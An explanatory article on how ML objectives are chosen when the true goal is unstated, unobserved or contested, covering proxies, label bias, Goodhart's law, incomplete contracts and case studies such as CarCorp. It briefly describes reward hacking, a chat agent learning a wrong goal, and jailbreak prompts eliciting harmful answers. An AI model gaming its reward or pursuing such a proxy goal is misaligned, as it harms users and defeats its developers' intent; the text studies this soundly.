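# Choosing the objective of a machine learning system when the true goal is unknown or disputed

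## Goals, target variables and proxies

A machine learning system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its developers choose a quantity that a computer can calculate, called the objective, and an algorithm adjusts the program's numerical parameters to make that quantity as high or as low as it can. The objective might be the share of emails sorted correctly for a spam filter, or the minutes that visitors spend watching for a video site.

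People rarely want the exact quantity an algorithm optimises. They want an inbox they can trust, or an evening they won't regret. Sometimes the difference is too small to matter. But often nobody can say exactly what they want, nobody has a record of it, or the people concerned want different things. The developers must still give the algorithm something to optimise, so they choose a proxy. A stronger algorithm can optimise the proxy better, but it does not solve the separate problem of choosing a good one.

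### From a "good" salesperson to a number

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) considers an employer who wants help hiring good sales staff. That wish is the goal, meaning what the people responsible for a system, or affected by it, want it to achieve, whether or not anyone can put it into words. The employer decides that good salespeople are personable. Social scientists call a quality like this a construct because nobody can observe it directly. Jacobs and Wallach brought the idea to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), which gives socioeconomic status as another example. To work with a construct, someone has to decide which observable facts will represent it.

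An employer may want personable employees, but that quality is hard to define and measure. Sales figures are much easier to monitor, so the employer may end up defining a good employee as the one with the highest predicted sales. Sales are then the target variable, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, and each past employee's sales figure is that person's label. The employer must also choose a loss function and a decision rule. The loss function is a formula that scores how far the predictions are from the labels. The decision rule turns predictions into actions, such as inviting the ten applicants with the highest predicted sales to an interview.

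Suppose the trained model predicts first-year sales of $500,000 for Ana and $400,000 for Ben. The employer hires both, and they sell $490,000 and $410,000, so each prediction was off by only $10,000. But Ana makes her sales by pressuring customers into purchases they regret, and few of them return, while Ben's customers keep coming back. Training measures only how accurately the model predicts sales, so the model does very well by that standard even if the employer would rather have Ben and the model has therefore ranked the two in the wrong order.

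Developers normally check a model on test data, which are records held back from training, but that would not have caught this problem because those records contain sales figures too. Passi and Barocas point out that when the same process labels the training data and the test data, as when arrests stand in for crime in both, the scores measure only how well the model predicts the label. The employer can use the held-back records to test later steps, such as the choice of loss function or the cut-off for an interview. Testing the earlier steps, from "good" to "personable" and from "personable" to sales, requires evidence from outside the data, such as conversations with customers.

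The choice of target variable also affects who gets hired. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes a mismatch between employee quality and past salary, which is used as a proxy for it. With this proxy, a person whose last employer underpaid her looks like a worse worker. Another target variable might serve the business just as well and penalize underpaid workers less.

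Projects seldom get from goal to target variable in one step. Passi and Barocas spent six months with a corporate data science team, which was working on a project for a firm they call CarCorp. The firm sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and the project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The staff agreed that a good lead was one the dealer could finance. Few dealers shared their lending decisions, however, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of its leads. Market wisdom held that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the target variable became whether a lead's score was above 500. The project still failed, partly because many scores came as ranges such as 476–525, which include 500, and the models did little better than chance in that range. When the project stopped, a business analyst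 attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling one low credit score from another, and no longer mentioned the original question of lead quality.

### How training uses an objective

In supervised learning, which the hiring model uses, developers start from past cases. Each case i has known facts xᵢ, such as an applicant's work history, and a label yᵢ, the sales that the person went on to make. The model is a function f that predicts the label from the facts. Training searches for parameters of f that minimize the average loss over n cases, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). A common choice for L is squared error, (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². The algorithm predicts, measures the loss, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Only the data and the choice of L carry information about what the employer wants.

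In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards rather than from a list of correct answers. The system acts, its surroundings respond, and code returns a number called the reward. For example, a chat agent on a shop's website might decide what to write to each customer and earn a reward equal to the value of each sale. Training looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counted a little less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1. The agent's actions change what happens next, so it has more ways to raise its score than a predictor does, and training may find some that no developer thought of. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking when it fails to serve the goal or harms it.

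Let U be the goal and P the proxy objective, the computable quantity that a system optimises in place of U. Both give a value to every action or outcome, but only P exists as code. Let Y* be the construct and Y the target variable. In the hiring case, Y* is how personable the new staff are, which U depends on, and Y is their sales. The system selects the people with the highest predicted Y, so P is the predicted sales of the people it selects.

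P is misspecified when it differs from U in a way that changes which actions or people the system favours. A difference such as P = 2U + 3 is harmless because the ranking stays the same, so choosing by P is as good as choosing by U. With Ana and Ben the order is reversed, since P(Ana) > P(Ben) but U(Ana) < U(Ben).

Collecting more data reduces the effect of random error in the target variable, but not of systematic error. If Y* is on the same scale as sales, we can write Y = Y* + b + e, where e is luck and b is, say, the extra $50,000 a year that anyone sells in a busy airport shop. Luck averages out, and with a hundred times as many records its effect on an average shrinks to a tenth. The $50,000 stays in the airport staff's labels however many records the employer collects, unless someone knows to correct for it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states: "A poor target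 variable cannot be ironed out with additional data." An error like b, which systematically shifts the target variable away from the construct, often by different amounts for different groups, is called label bias.

### Three ways a goal can be missing

Sometimes nobody can state the goal. An employer may recognize a good salesperson but be unable to write down what makes one good. The missing information is in people's heads, and questions, examples or choices between cases may bring it out.

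In other cases the goal is clear, but nobody can observe whether it has been met. An employer might want staff whose customers are still pleased with their purchase five years later. No record of that exists at the time of hiring. The remedy is measurement, which could mean a follow-up survey, a better record, or waiting.

People disagree about some goals because they value different things. Passi and Barocas recount an example from American college admissions. A university can give one needy student a $20,000 scholarship, or split the money among four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each of the four gets $5,000 off and pays the rest, which brings in an extra $240,000 over four years. Even a perfect model of who will enroll at what price would not settle whether the university should do this. To settle a contested goal like this one, people need some way of deciding,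 such as a vote, a negotiation or an authority that the parties accept.

Whether a goal is unstated, unobserved or contested depends on what information would settle the question. The goal is unstated if the missing information is what someone means or would choose on reflection, and unobserved if it is a fact about the world that nobody has recorded. The goal is contested if people would still disagree after learning all the facts and everyone's considered wishes.

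The test is useful because the situations can look alike from a distance. At CarCorp, some staff thought a good lead was one with a good salary, and others thought it was one who wanted a car that the dealer had in stock. That sounds like a conflict of values, yet they all accepted that a good lead was one that brought the dealer business. They had differed about the measure. What remained was a problem of observation, since the dealers kept their decisions to themselves. (The borrowers had no part in this agreement, and they might well have defined a good lead differently.)

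### Telling a wrong objective from other failures

A system can also disappoint when its objective is fine. The simplest case is inaccurate prediction, as when the model forecasts $500,000 in sales for someone who goes on to sell $200,000. More records or a better model may fix that, but they would not help in the case of Ana and Ben, where the forecasts were already right.

A less familiar failure is a model that learns a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. For example, the chat agent rewarded for sales might be trained on customers who always buy once they open the checkout page. A policy of getting people to that page then earns the same reward as a policy of selling to them, so the agent could learn either. On a site where people open the page to look up delivery costs, the agent may skilfully steer customers there and sell almost nothing. In *Unsolved Problems in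 ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) call such mistakes competent errors, giving the example of a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight with a credit card but picks the wrong destination.

Outer alignment is the match between the goal U and the objective P that developers train on. Inner alignment is the match between P and the goal that the trained model's behaviour serves. The pressure on Ana's customers is a failure of outer alignment, and the checkout page is a failure of inner alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues describe alignment as building models that "represent and safely optimize hard-to-specify human values", which requires both outer and inner alignment.

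To tell which failure has occurred, one can work out what score the bad behaviour would get under P. If the score is high, the objective is at fault. If the score is low, the problem is in what the model learned. Scattered mistakes then suggest that the model is inaccurate, while mistakes that repeatedly lead to the same unwanted result suggest that it learned a different goal. The distinction is not always this clear. One could plausibly say that the chat agent's developers specified their objective badly by training the agent only on customers who bought.

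### Wiener, Kerr and Goodhart

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned about wrong objectives in 1960, before most of machine learning existed. He was considering checkers programs that compared the games they had won and lost, reweighted the factors they used to evaluate a position, and could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) asked what would happen if a similar learning machine controlled a push-button war. It could not learn from real wars, so it would have to learn from a war game. If the game's rules for victory did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He also gave the everyday example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose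 owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too fast, or too irrevocably, for anyone to step in once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". People often quote him without that condition. A rough objective does less damage where people can watch a system and correct it in time.

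Steven Kerr, a management scholar, made a similar point about people in a 1975 paper. Its updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), describes universities that hope for good teaching but reward publications, and an insurance company that wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately but measured accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Patients complain when they are paid too little and tend to keep quiet when they are paid too much, so new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" If 100 claims don't make clear which of two operations took place, and half were for the more expensive one, a clerk who always pays the lower rate and a clerk who always pays the higher rate will each get 50 wrong, but the first may receive 50 complaints and the second almost none.

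Kerr blamed, among other things, managers' fascination with simple, countable criteria, the greater visibility of some parts of a job, and hypocrisy. In cases of hypocrisy, the people in charge are getting the behaviour they want, whatever they claim to hope for, so the official goal was never U. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so a reward that looks foolish may be a sensible way of pursuing both. A gap between what an organisation rewards and what it professes is a reason to ask what it is trying to do, but does not by itself prove a mistake.

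The best-known name in this history is that of the economist Charles Goodhart, who did not mean his law very seriously. In 1971 the British monetary authorities changed how they managed money and credit. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks in several countries were starting to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. The money supply can be measured in several ways, and each country picked the measure that had followed national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust explained some of the breakdown, but it seemed worst for the measures that the authorities had chosen as targets.

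At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a later account, which a central-banking blog posted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He also said that it tends to hold because people change their behaviour to meet the target, and because authorities who have set a target like to show that they have met it. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997, and is stronger than Goodhart's claim because it drops "tend to". Researchers, including Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, have since tried to establish when optimising a proxy helps an unknown goal and when it harms it.

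Goodhart himself later applied the idea to machine learning. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyses a model that is trained on unmanipulated data and then used on people who know that a model will assess them and spend money or effort to change its inputs. For example, a job applicant who learns that a hiring model gives higher scores to work histories containing a certain phrase can add that phrase.

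## Why the true goal is often unknown

Developers would choose fewer bad proxies if they had a complete description of the goal, but one argument holds that nobody can provide one. According to this argument, people know more than they can put into words, form many of their preferences only when they have to choose, and can't foresee every situation in which a system will have to act. If so, nobody can write a complete objective in advance, meaning one that ranks the possible actions according to the true goal in every situation the system meets.

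The argument has exceptions. The rules of chess determine the result of every game, so a programmer can write down the whole objective of a chess program. The argument applies to open-ended tasks such as hiring, medicine or conversation, but even there its premises need evidence.

### The premises

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". We can pick out a familiar face in a crowd, for example, without being able to say how we recognise it. Data scientists run into the same difficulty when they ask experts for definitions. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports an interview with a data scientist who wanted to label animal diseases in veterinary records. The vets could not give a rule for which dogs have diabetes, but they could tell from a dog's notes when a label was wrong. So the data scientist drafted a rule,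 went through the misclassified animals with a vet, added a condition (on the white blood cell count, for instance) and tried again. This took 20 to 30 rounds, and the data scientist was content to leave about 10% of cases mislabelled. Most of the vets' knowledge did come out in the end, so Polanyi's point applies more to what people can state when first asked than to what they can convey through examples.

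The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic came to the view that people often construct a preference on the spot, and that the way they are asked influences which one they construct. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 10% chance of $90, so that each is worth $9 on average. In experiments that Lichtenstein and Slovic published in 1971, many people chose the likelier win when picking between two bets like these, but put a higher price on the other bet when asked to name prices. Someone with a settled preference should favor the same bet however the question is asked. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain the effect away in 1979, but found it again in their own experiments.

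If people construct their preferences when asked, there may be no existing preference for a developer to record. For example, hospital staff may never have thought about how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more case of sepsis. If a developer asks, they will give a number, but a differently worded question might have produced a different one. People do have some stable preferences, such as patients' wish to live. They are most likely to construct preferences about unfamiliar trade-offs, which are what developers tend to ask about.

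Another of Guerdan and colleagues' participants encountered an unforeseen situation with an automatic essay scorer, which marked school essays from 1 to 6. The team judged candidate models by quadratic weighted kappa, the field's usual measure of agreement with human graders. The models that did best on it almost never gave a 6, probably because the measure penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Suppose an essay has a 40% chance of getting a 6 from a human grader, a 30% chance of a 5 and a 30% chance of a 4. Predicting 6 gives an expected squared error of 0.3 × 1² + 0.3 × 2² = 1.5. Predicting 5 gives 0.4 × 1² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.7, so 5 is the better prediction by this standard even though 6 is the most likely mark. The team had not expected some students to rewrite an essay 30, 40 or even 60 times to get a perfect score. It eventually chose a measure that left them some chance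 of getting one.

Thirty yes-or-no facts about a case allow more than a billion combinations. A short formula can cover them all, as squared error covers every essay that anyone could write, but nobody has looked at most of the results, so nobody knows whether they would accept them. An instruction such as "do what we would want if we had thought about it" also covers everything, but a computer can't calculate it without some way of finding out what people would want. Systems that infer an objective from behaviour try to find this out.

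The premises support the conclusion for open-ended tasks, but the conclusion is modest, because an incomplete objective can still be good enough if its errors are rare or easy to correct.

### Incomplete contracts

Employers and lawyers faced this problem long before programmers did. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function to an employment contract. Ideally, the person who wants a job done (the principal) and the person who does it (the agent) would sign a complete contingent contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. In practice they almost never can. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

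Some contracts have gaps because the parties overlooked something, or because planning for everything would have taken more effort than it was worth. Other gaps concern things that no court could check. An employer may want shop staff to be kind when no one is watching, but there is little point in promising a bonus for it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart to each of these causes in machine learning, where developers overlook circumstances, decide that further engineering is not worth the money, or want to reward something that no known technique can teach.

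People also leave gaps on purpose. Two firms that expect to know more next year may sign a short contract now and renegotiate later, or rely on a judge to fill in the rest if they disagree. A developer who releases a system with a rough reward function and plans to improve it does much the same. Whether that is wise depends on what the system could do in the meantime.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If so, developers need a way to design rewards that they know are incomplete. According to contract theory, it is sometimes better to reward a measurable task less than one could. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the example of teachers, whose pupils' test scores are easy to measure but whose success in teaching creative problem solving is not.

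Suppose a teacher divides ten hours a week between test preparation (t) and creative work (c), and the value of her teaching is √t + √c, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. On a fixed salary, she splits her time evenly, for a total value of √5 + √5 ≈ 4.5. If the school pays a bonus for test scores, she might spend nine hours on preparation and one on creative work. The value from test preparation then rises from about 2.2 to 3, but the total falls to 3 + 1 = 4.

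Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the result to a self-driving car. Developers can easily reward the car for arriving quickly, but it is hard to reward it for letting other drivers in. A strong reward for speed may outweigh a weak and unreliable one for courtesy, so the developers may do better to weaken the reward for speed. A fixed salary works for teachers because most have their own reasons to teach well, but a car has nothing besides its reward to make it courteous. Its developers therefore still need some signal for courtesy, however rough.

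Human workers have interests of their own, so a contract has to give them a reason to serve someone else's. A machine has no interests before its developers train it, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the conflict starts with training. The trained machine acts to raise the reward that its developers wrote, and wherever that reward differs from the goal, the machine may raise the reward at the expense of the goal.

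*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) extends the contract analogy to large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. Developers commonly train these models with a reward derived from people's judgements of sample answers. The samples are finite, and users will type things that none of the judges saw. Even a rule that applies may be too vague to decide a case. "No harmful bias", for example, leaves open what counts as harm and what counts as bias, and both depend on context. The analogy is strained when the paper describes a model as accepting or rejecting the contract, since nobody negotiates with a model during training, but the point about gaps does not depend on that description.

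### What fills the gaps for people

Contracts work surprisingly well given how incomplete they are. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Later, somebody puts a vase of water in its path. The reward does not depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. If the principal hired a person on the same terms, paying per box and not mentioning vases, that person would walk around it.

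She does so because her contract includes more than its written terms. Courts read implied terms into contracts, and a reasonable worker knows roughly what they are. If she breaks the vase, her employer might charge her for it or dismiss her, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel bad. The implied terms also protect her, since they do not oblige her to finish the job if the employer has locked her out. Both sides can sign a short contract because they expect the same norms and institutions to settle whatever they left out.

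A fixed rule for the robot, such as a penalty for breaking things, would not be enough, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients and there is no time to go around the vase, almost nobody would care if the robot broke it. But if the patients believe that the vase is sacred and that breaking it would anger the gods, they would care very much. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing down a community's norms for a machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They argue that the machine must be able to predict which actions the people around it would condemn, and must count that condemnation against an action when choosing what to do. Children begin to learn this early, and between the ages of two and three they already understand that a rule can hold in one context and not in another.

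Machines have become better at this prediction since 2018. Language models learn a great deal about norms from their training text, and a current model would very probably advise the robot to go around the vase. But their knowledge has gaps. Stanczak and colleagues give the example of a model that suggests an evening in a bar to someone who lives where alcohol is illegal or frowned upon.

Making condemnation affect a model's behaviour is a separate problem. A model may be able to describe a norm accurately and still break it, if training has not tied its behaviour to what it can describe. People can still use carefully worded prompts to get harmful answers, even from models trained to refuse. The outside pressures on the human worker also have no obvious equivalent for a model, because nobody can fine it or damage its job prospects. Fining the company that built the model would give the company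 a reason to write a better objective, but it would still have to work out what that objective should be.

### How "lead quality" became a credit score

In Passi and Barocas's account of CarCorp, a seller of car-loan leads, the team changed its working definition of a good lead several times, each time for a practical reason.

| A good lead is one that… | Why the team moved on |
|---|---|
| has high "quality" | Staff had different ideas of what quality was |
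| a given dealer could finance | Dealers had different approval processes, so the team needed to learn from their decisions |
| resembles the leads a dealer has approved before | Few dealers shared their decisions |
| has a credit score above 500 | The models failed in the 476–525 band, and the project stopped |

The search for dealers' decisions failed because dealers gained little by sharing them. The data scientists advised CarCorp to start collecting the decisions anyway, but both teams also looked for something they could use at once. Credit scores were the obvious candidate, but CarCorp could not legally obtain anyone's exact score from a credit bureau without that person's consent, and borrowers had no reason to give consent to a company that did not lend. CarCorp did have score ranges from business partners and other agencies for about 100,000 people. Adding these ranges to the data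 helped analysts predict more accurately who would get a loan, so the team hoped to predict the ranges for the other 90% of leads.

The partners used different ranges. One might use 476–525 where another used 451–500, so a data scientist had to reconcile them before training. The business analysts' rule about 500 removed most of this work, since leads in 376–425 and 401–450 were both below 500. The rule did not help with leads whose range spanned 500, for whom an accurate prediction mattered most. The team tried free tax data by postal area, but it made no difference. They considered buying better data from a credit bureau, but could not tell whether it would help without buying it first. The project ended two months later.

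Each redefinition also changed who would benefit. When the task was to match leads with dealers, almost every borrower had some chance of reaching a dealer. With the cut-off, a borrower with a score of 480 would reach nobody, even if dealers had lent to people like her before. But matching would have reproduced the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudice, whereas the cut-off might have led some dealers to consider people they used to pass over. Someone who cares most about borrowers' chances of a loan therefore has reason to prefer matching, while someone most concerned with reducing biased lending may prefer the cut-off. CarCorp's original request for better leads did not settle the choice, and Passi and Barocas report that nobody on the project discussed it explicitly.

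This is good evidence that a goal can leave open questions that nobody notices until they start building something. Passi and Barocas go further and say that a lead's quality does not exist until someone defines and measures it, which seems too strong. The dealers approved or refused each borrower whether or not CarCorp found out, and with records of those decisions the team could have kept its earlier definition.

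### How data scientists settle on a target

CarCorp was one firm, and Passi and Barocas chose this project because the work of defining the problem was so visible in it. Guerdan and colleagues looked for a wider pattern by interviewing 15 data scientists in late 2023, eight from education and seven from health care, for about an hour each. The participants described a project of their own and then worked on an invented task, such as choosing a target variable for a model to find students at academic risk.

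The textbook approach to measurement is to define a construct, design a test for it, and then collect data. Participants in a study by Guerdan and colleagues usually started instead with whatever records they had and tried out targets until one seemed good enough. The researchers call this *bricolage*, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials at hand.

In one study, data scientists judged a target variable by five criteria: validity (how well it captures the intended concept), predictive performance, simplicity, the resources it requires, and portability (whether it would still work at another school or hospital). These criteria often conflicted, and participants tended to compromise on validity. Several set a fixed minimum for performance. One would continue a project only if the model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one at least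 70% of the time (an AUC of 0.7), compared with 50% for guessing. No participant described a similar minimum for validity. How much validity they required depended on the stakes and on whether they could compensate for a weak target in other ways, such as through the user interface.

When a target fell short on one of the criteria, participants often swapped it for another. One participant, who was building a model to predict complications of diabetes, began with heart disease but found it hard to predict and switched to kidney function. The available blood measurements tracked kidney function so closely that they were almost part of its definition, and it was doubtful whether the model had predicted anything. The participant accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic. CarCorp also swapped targets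 when it moved from dealers' decisions to credit scores.

Participants also combined several outcomes into one target. One wanted to measure the work ethic of new college students and reasoned that test scores show what students know, while grades also reflect how hard they work. The measure was a student's actual grade average minus the average that a model predicted from test scores. If the model predicts 3.4 and the student has 2.9, the result is −0.5, which suggests a poor work ethic, though an evening job or a sick parent could also explain it. The participant found some support for the measure, as it matched later dropout and graduation fairly well, and students with low values seemed more willing to copy homework. But composite targets can be hard to explain. Another participant gave up on a composite measure of student engagement because colleagues did not trust it when it contradicted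 their hopes for a new product feature.

Some of the participants' compromises were sensible, since it would be odd to halt a low-stakes project for lack of a perfect measure. But they did not always compromise. One abandoned an accurate model for coeliac disease after realising that its training data covered only patients who had already looked ill enough for a doctor to test, while the clinic wanted to screen everyone. The study relies on what participants remembered and chose to share, and Guerdan and colleagues recruited them through their own professional networks, so it can't show how common any of this is.

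### An experiment on performance bias

Memories of past projects also can't show what people would have chosen with different information. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, tested this with 48 participants who had all completed at least a course or tutorial in machine learning. The participants had to imagine working for a university during the Covid-19 pandemic and choose a target variable for a model that would find students with mental health problems or falling grades.

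For each task, participants had ten yes-or-no survey answers. Some were clearly relevant, such as frequent worry about one's mental health, and others, such as frequent hand washing, were not. Participants could use one answer or combine two with "or", which made 55 possible targets. The software trained a model for any chosen target almost instantly and displayed its sensitivity, the share of true cases the model detects. Guo and colleagues had set up the data so that the more relevant answers were harder to predict.

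The participants used four versions of the software. One made no recommendations, another ranked all the targets by sensitivity, and a third ranked them by relevance, which a language model scored by comparing the wording of the target with that of the goal. The fourth used both measures and put at the top the targets that no other target could beat on one measure without doing worse on the other. Each participant did two tasks, each with a different version, so 24 people used each version.

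People chose more relevant targets when the software displayed relevance scores. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect.

| Comparison (more relevant choices first) | g, relevance scored by the language model | g, relevance from participants' own judgements |
|---|---|---|
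| Ranked by relevance vs no recommendations | 1.14 | No significant difference reported |
| Ranked by both vs no recommendations | 1.16 | 0.75 (p = 0.066) |
| Ranked by relevance vs ranked by sensitivity | 1.33 | 0.78 |
| Ranked by both vs ranked by sensitivity | 1.34 | 0.84 |

The middle column probably makes the relevance displays look better than they are. Guo and colleagues scored the choices with the same language model that produced the scores shown in half of the versions, and people who can see a score tend to pick things that do well on it. For the last column, they estimated relevance from the participants' own comparisons. The differences in that column are smaller, and the differences from the version without recommendations are no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

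Guo and colleagues call the preference for easily predicted targets "performance bias" and suggest that fast prototyping encourages it. Participants without recommendations began with relevant targets and drifted towards ones with higher sensitivity as they tried more. That fits the explanation, but every version of the software was fast, so the experiment can't show that slower tools would have prevented the drift. It shows more directly that people give less weight to relevance when the only number on the screen measures something else. An earlier paper with the same title by Guo, Gotz and Wang (2025) reported a similar bias among 20 participants when a machine recommended targets by performance.

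The participants did not seem to notice. Whichever version they had used, they rated their final choice as moderately relevant on average and were about equally satisfied with it. This is roughly what we would expect if they were forming their preferences while choosing, but also if they had a stable view of relevance and found it tiring to judge 55 targets without help. In interviews, 18 of them said the scores had been useful, which fits the second explanation. The participants were students with at most 15 minutes for each task, and an experienced clinician or teacher might pay less attention to either number. Still, coding assistants and automated modelling tools now make it easy to test dozens of targets in an afternoon, and those tools measure performance by default.

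### The objection from profit

A business owner might say that a firm already has a known, measurable goal, which is profit. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss an idea from economics that would put this goal to use. If a contract can't cover everything an agent should care about, the principal can sell the firm to the agent, who then has a reason to care about whatever affects its profits. For a machine, the equivalent would be a reward that reflects the results of the whole business. They suggest that a system for tagging photographs on a social network might be rewarded for the size of the network, advertising revenue, staff retention, and the absence of bad publicity. When Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas, it probably did some damage on all of these counts, none of which an ordinary measure of tagging accuracy would include.

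Profit is difficult to use as an objective because most of the profit an owner cares about lies in the future. Suppose CarCorp can sell each dealer a large number of weak leads, for a profit of $100 a year, or a smaller number of good ones, for $80. Each year, 60% of dealers with weak leads renew, compared with 90% of those with good leads. Over time, a dealer who starts with weak leads is worth an average of 100 + 60 + 36 + … = $250, and one who starts with good leads is worth 80 + 72 + 64.8 + … = $800. But a model trained on the first year's profit would favour the weak leads. To do better, the firm has to estimate how many dealers will renew, which means using past renewals as a proxy for future ones. CarCorp's project manager seems to have understood this, since he wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. He was already using lead quality as a proxy for future profit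 before anyone had thought of using credit scores.

Waiting for the profits does not help much, because by then the market has changed and the firm has already had to use some model. It would also be hard to separate the model's effect on profit from the effects of prices, competitors or the economy. Using advertising revenue or staff turnover to reward a photo tagger has the same drawback, because many other things affect them.

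The objection is right about a firm that cares only about long-run profit. Its goal is unobserved rather than unstated, and better measurement is the remedy. Even then, the owners have to decide how much future profit is worth to them today. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a dollar in ten years is worth about 61 cents now, and at 15% about 25 cents. An owner who plans to sell the firm next spring may therefore want a different model from one who hopes to leave it to her children, even if both say they want profit.

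## When people disagree about the goal

If two owners disagree about how far ahead their firm should plan, one can end the dispute by buying the other's share. But families in a school district all have to live with one timetable, so if some want cheaper buses and others want school to start later, somebody must decide how much weight to give each preference. Research on buses or sleep would not settle the question, because the families disagree about the goal.

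In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber contrasted "tame" problems, such as solving an equation, with "wicked" ones, such as reducing poverty or deciding where to put a motorway. Anyone who solves an equation can show that the answer is right. But a planner who wants to reduce poverty must first decide whether it consists of low incomes, a weak economy or a lack of skills, and each answer suggests a different remedy. People with different interests will then disagree about how good the result is, and no test can prove either side wrong.

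Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems, some of which have little to do with values. For example, the effects of a plan may continue for decades, and each city is different. These properties create gaps in knowledge, which research can at least narrow. Officials who call a whole problem wicked may give up on evidence that would have settled part of it.

### Putting a price on an early start

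Suppose a school district can save money by staggering start times so that one bus can serve several schools. Its staff have worked out four plans.

| Plan | Yearly saving | Schools moved to an early start |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | 20% |
| B | $6 million | 5% |
| C | $5 million | 8% |
| D | $7 million | 12% |

The district can drop plan C, because plan B saves more and moves fewer schools. Between any two of the remaining plans, A, B and D, one saves more and the other moves fewer schools. These three make up the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option matches or beats on every count. Everyone who wants to save money and avoid early starts should accept that the choice is between these three, but the frontier isn't enough to decide which one to pick.

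The district could choose between the plans by setting a trade-off weight w, the number of millions it would give up to spare one percentage point of its schools an early start. Plan A is then worth 10 − 20w and plan B is worth 6 − 5w. A is better only if 4 > 15w, so w must be below about 0.27. At w = 0.2, A is ahead by 6 to 5, and at w = 0.4, B is ahead by 4 to 2.

No record of bus costs or bell times contains the right value of w. An economist could ask families what they would pay to avoid an early start, but a poor family will offer less than a rich one for the same trouble, and whether to correct for that is another question about values. Averaging can also hide the dispute. If half the families put w at 0 and half at 0.6, the average is 0.3 and plan B wins. If the share who say 0 rises to 56%, the average falls to 0.264 and plan A wins, though nobody has changed their mind and hardly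 anyone holds a view near the average. (Voting and other ways of combining views have problems of their own.)

Some people would refuse to trade certain objectives against others at all. In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue that a weighted sum makes sense only if the objectives are measurable, comparable, stable across situations and legitimate to trade against each other. For AI assistants, they think a helpful answer should not make a leak of private data acceptable. They would treat privacy in such a case as a constraint, a limit the system may not cross whatever it could gain.

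Constraints and weights can lead to different choices. Plan D beats plan B only if w is below 0.14, and beats plan A only if w is above 0.375, so no single weight makes it the best choice. But if the district allows at most 15% of schools to move and then picks the plan that saves the most, it will choose D. The district then gives up the extra $3 million that plan A would have saved, whether or not anyone has calculated that loss. Someone who believes that children have a right to a decent night's sleep may think the limit is well worth that much.

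### An operator with its own objective

The district in this example is trying to serve its families, but the organisation that chooses the objective often has interests that differ from the public's. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) models this with an employer who selects applicants by predicted productivity. Society's objective is to maximise the sum of ψ × θ over everyone selected, where θ is a person's expected productivity and ψ is a weight that depends on their group. The employer maximises the same sum with private weights, λ, in place of ψ.

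An employer and the public may agree on every prediction and still want to hire different people. Suppose the public gives people from a disadvantaged group a weight of 1.25 and everyone else a weight of 1. If the cut-off for everyone else is a predicted productivity of 100, it should be 80 for the disadvantaged group, because 1.25 × 80 = 100. A prejudiced employer who gives the group a weight of 0.8 would set their cut-off at 125.

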